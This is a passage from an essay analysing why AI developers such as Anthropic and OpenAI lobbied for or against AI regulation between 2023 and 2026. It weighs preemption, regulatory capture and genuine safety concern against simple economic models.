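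Hashim quotes a different explanation from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will be unable to enforce them against everyone. The Department of Commerce had imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, so the company might well want a judge to stand between it and the department. It might even distrust a licensing system that let Commerce choose the evaluators. That fear explains the limits on state courts and legislatures less well.

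Anthropic replied that it had been making the draft's proposals publicly since June. But in June it had also said that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own framework, according to Quartz (2026). A bill based on that framework meets this condition by definition, even if it is less strict than the state laws it would replace. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

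### Asking for a speed limit

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, which strengthened the threat of regulation in Congress but not in the executive branch. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an appetite for strict AI rules among the new members but notes that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

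On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and government power over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before each further step.

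The models can explain why companies would ask for stricter rules as the threat of regulation grows. A company that expects a law of strictness M with probability ρ will accept any standard up to M√ρ if that standard is certain. If M is 1, the limit is 0.45 when the law has a 20 per cent chance of passing and 0.63 when it has a 40 per cent chance. A company that endorsed only transparency in 2025 could therefore endorse much stricter rules in 2026 without any change in its aims.

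But the formula covers only what a company would accept, not what it would ask for. A company trying only to minimise its costs should offer the least that legislators would settle for, as Anthropic's critics think it did in October. A company with that aim had no obvious reason to suggest a power to block training while the president was resisting rules of any kind.

Anthropic also pushed back its release schedule on its own and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Under the race model's formula, it would lose about 6 per cent of its sales if it shared a market with one equal rival and lost six weeks every year. It has also adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Parekh (2026). That is 16 to 23 per cent of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

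That gap could have two explanations. A developer that fears being overtaken will do less alone than it would like all developers to do together, and Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. A developer that wanted to slow its rivals would also do a little voluntarily and ask for a law that requires much more.

### Three explanations of the same conduct

Those who think the voluntary steps are preemption can point to their timing and to the proposals that came with them. The accord followed a run of alarming incidents, and the White House treated it as the answer to them. OpenAI asked California to accept voluntary agreements as compliance. Anthropic's draft would have replaced existing state laws with a federal law that would be hard to tighten. Hashim warns that the draft could close off stronger regulation when Congress is unusually open to it. On this view, a company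 risks little by publicly calling for regulation that a president is likely to veto, so its private draft is better evidence of what it wants.

The main problem with the preemption account is that developers kept asking for binding rules. A firm that has put off a law doesn't usually ask legislators to pass one. The account fits OpenAI and Meta better than Anthropic, at least until the autumn of 2026.

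Sacks offered a second explanation in November, when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large developer with one family of models can absorb but businesses with many small custom models can't. This argument is stronger than a general suspicion of large companies, because fixed costs can keep competitors out altogether.

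In Denicolò's market with a newcomer, a rule requiring audits can raise the established firm's profit by keeping the newcomer out. Without the rule, the newcomer would earn 0.111 and pay 0.1 to enter, for a profit of 0.011. An audit that costs each firm 0.02 would make entry unprofitable. The established firm would then earn 0.23 as a monopolist after paying for its own audit, up from 0.111 with the newcomer in the market.

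An exemption for small companies reverses the result. If the newcomer doesn't have to pay for an audit, it enters, and the established firm earns only 0.091. Lawfare describes thresholds of $500 million in annual revenue meant to spare smaller developers, but reports that startups dispute whether they do. A large customer may require a startup to meet the same standards, or the startup may expect to cross the threshold soon. An exemption also carries risk, since safety advocates worry about small models that anybody can download and alter.

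Some people who want more regulation also support Sacks's charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. A limit on the pace of development could benefit the leader by keeping the other developers behind it. But a wait before using each new model to build the next would be the biggest setback for the developer whose models are best at that work, which may well be the leader.

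The companies give a third explanation, that the danger is real and competition prevents any of them from dealing with it alone. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices attract talented staff and this pushes other companies to adopt the same practices. When recruits join because of such a practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. In the terms of the models, some restraint helps a company's hiring enough that the company would practise it without any threat of a law.

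In the same essay, Amodei also gives the reason for wanting a law. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead. The employees' letter supports this account, because its signatories came from rival companies and few of them would have gained from a rule that hurt their own employer. But they often own shares in those companies, and a rule that protected all the large developers from newcomers would benefit them all.

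These explanations can all be true at once, so evidence for one motive is not evidence against the others. A chief executive may fear a catastrophe, prefer a law that rivals must also obey, and want that law to burden the company as little as possible.

### Threat, technology and government changed together

The threat of regulation grew between 2023 and 2026, but other things that might explain what companies did also changed. AI systems developed from chatbots into agents, some of which accidentally broke into real organisations' computer systems. The US president in 2023 asked companies for pledges and issued an executive order on AI, but his successor opposed new rules. Anthropic grew from a young startup into a company preparing to go public, with far more to lose from a scandal or a badly designed law.

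Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047 in 2024, supported a transparency law in 2025, and wanted compulsory tests in June 2026 and a speed limit in November. The theory that firms concede more under a stronger threat predicts this sequence, but so does the simpler theory that people worry more as a technology becomes more dangerous. The only exception to the trend is the October draft, which was milder than the leading federal bill when both the threat and the danger were growing. Neither theory predicts it, and critics and the company disagree about what it means.

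Comparing companies within one episode removes some of these problems. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same bill and the same governor, and had much the same technology, but they took different positions, so the threat alone can't have determined what they did. Convictions, expected costs, political strategy or the amendments Anthropic had won could each explain the difference. The same few companies also appear in every episode, so a firm with an unusual chief executive counts as several observations when it is really one.

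These episodes also don't show which laws voluntary effort prevented, because a bill that was never written would not appear among them. Before SB 1047 failed, the governor heard from companies, investors, researchers and members of Congress at the same time, so nobody can say how much the developers' own lobbying contributed to its failure.
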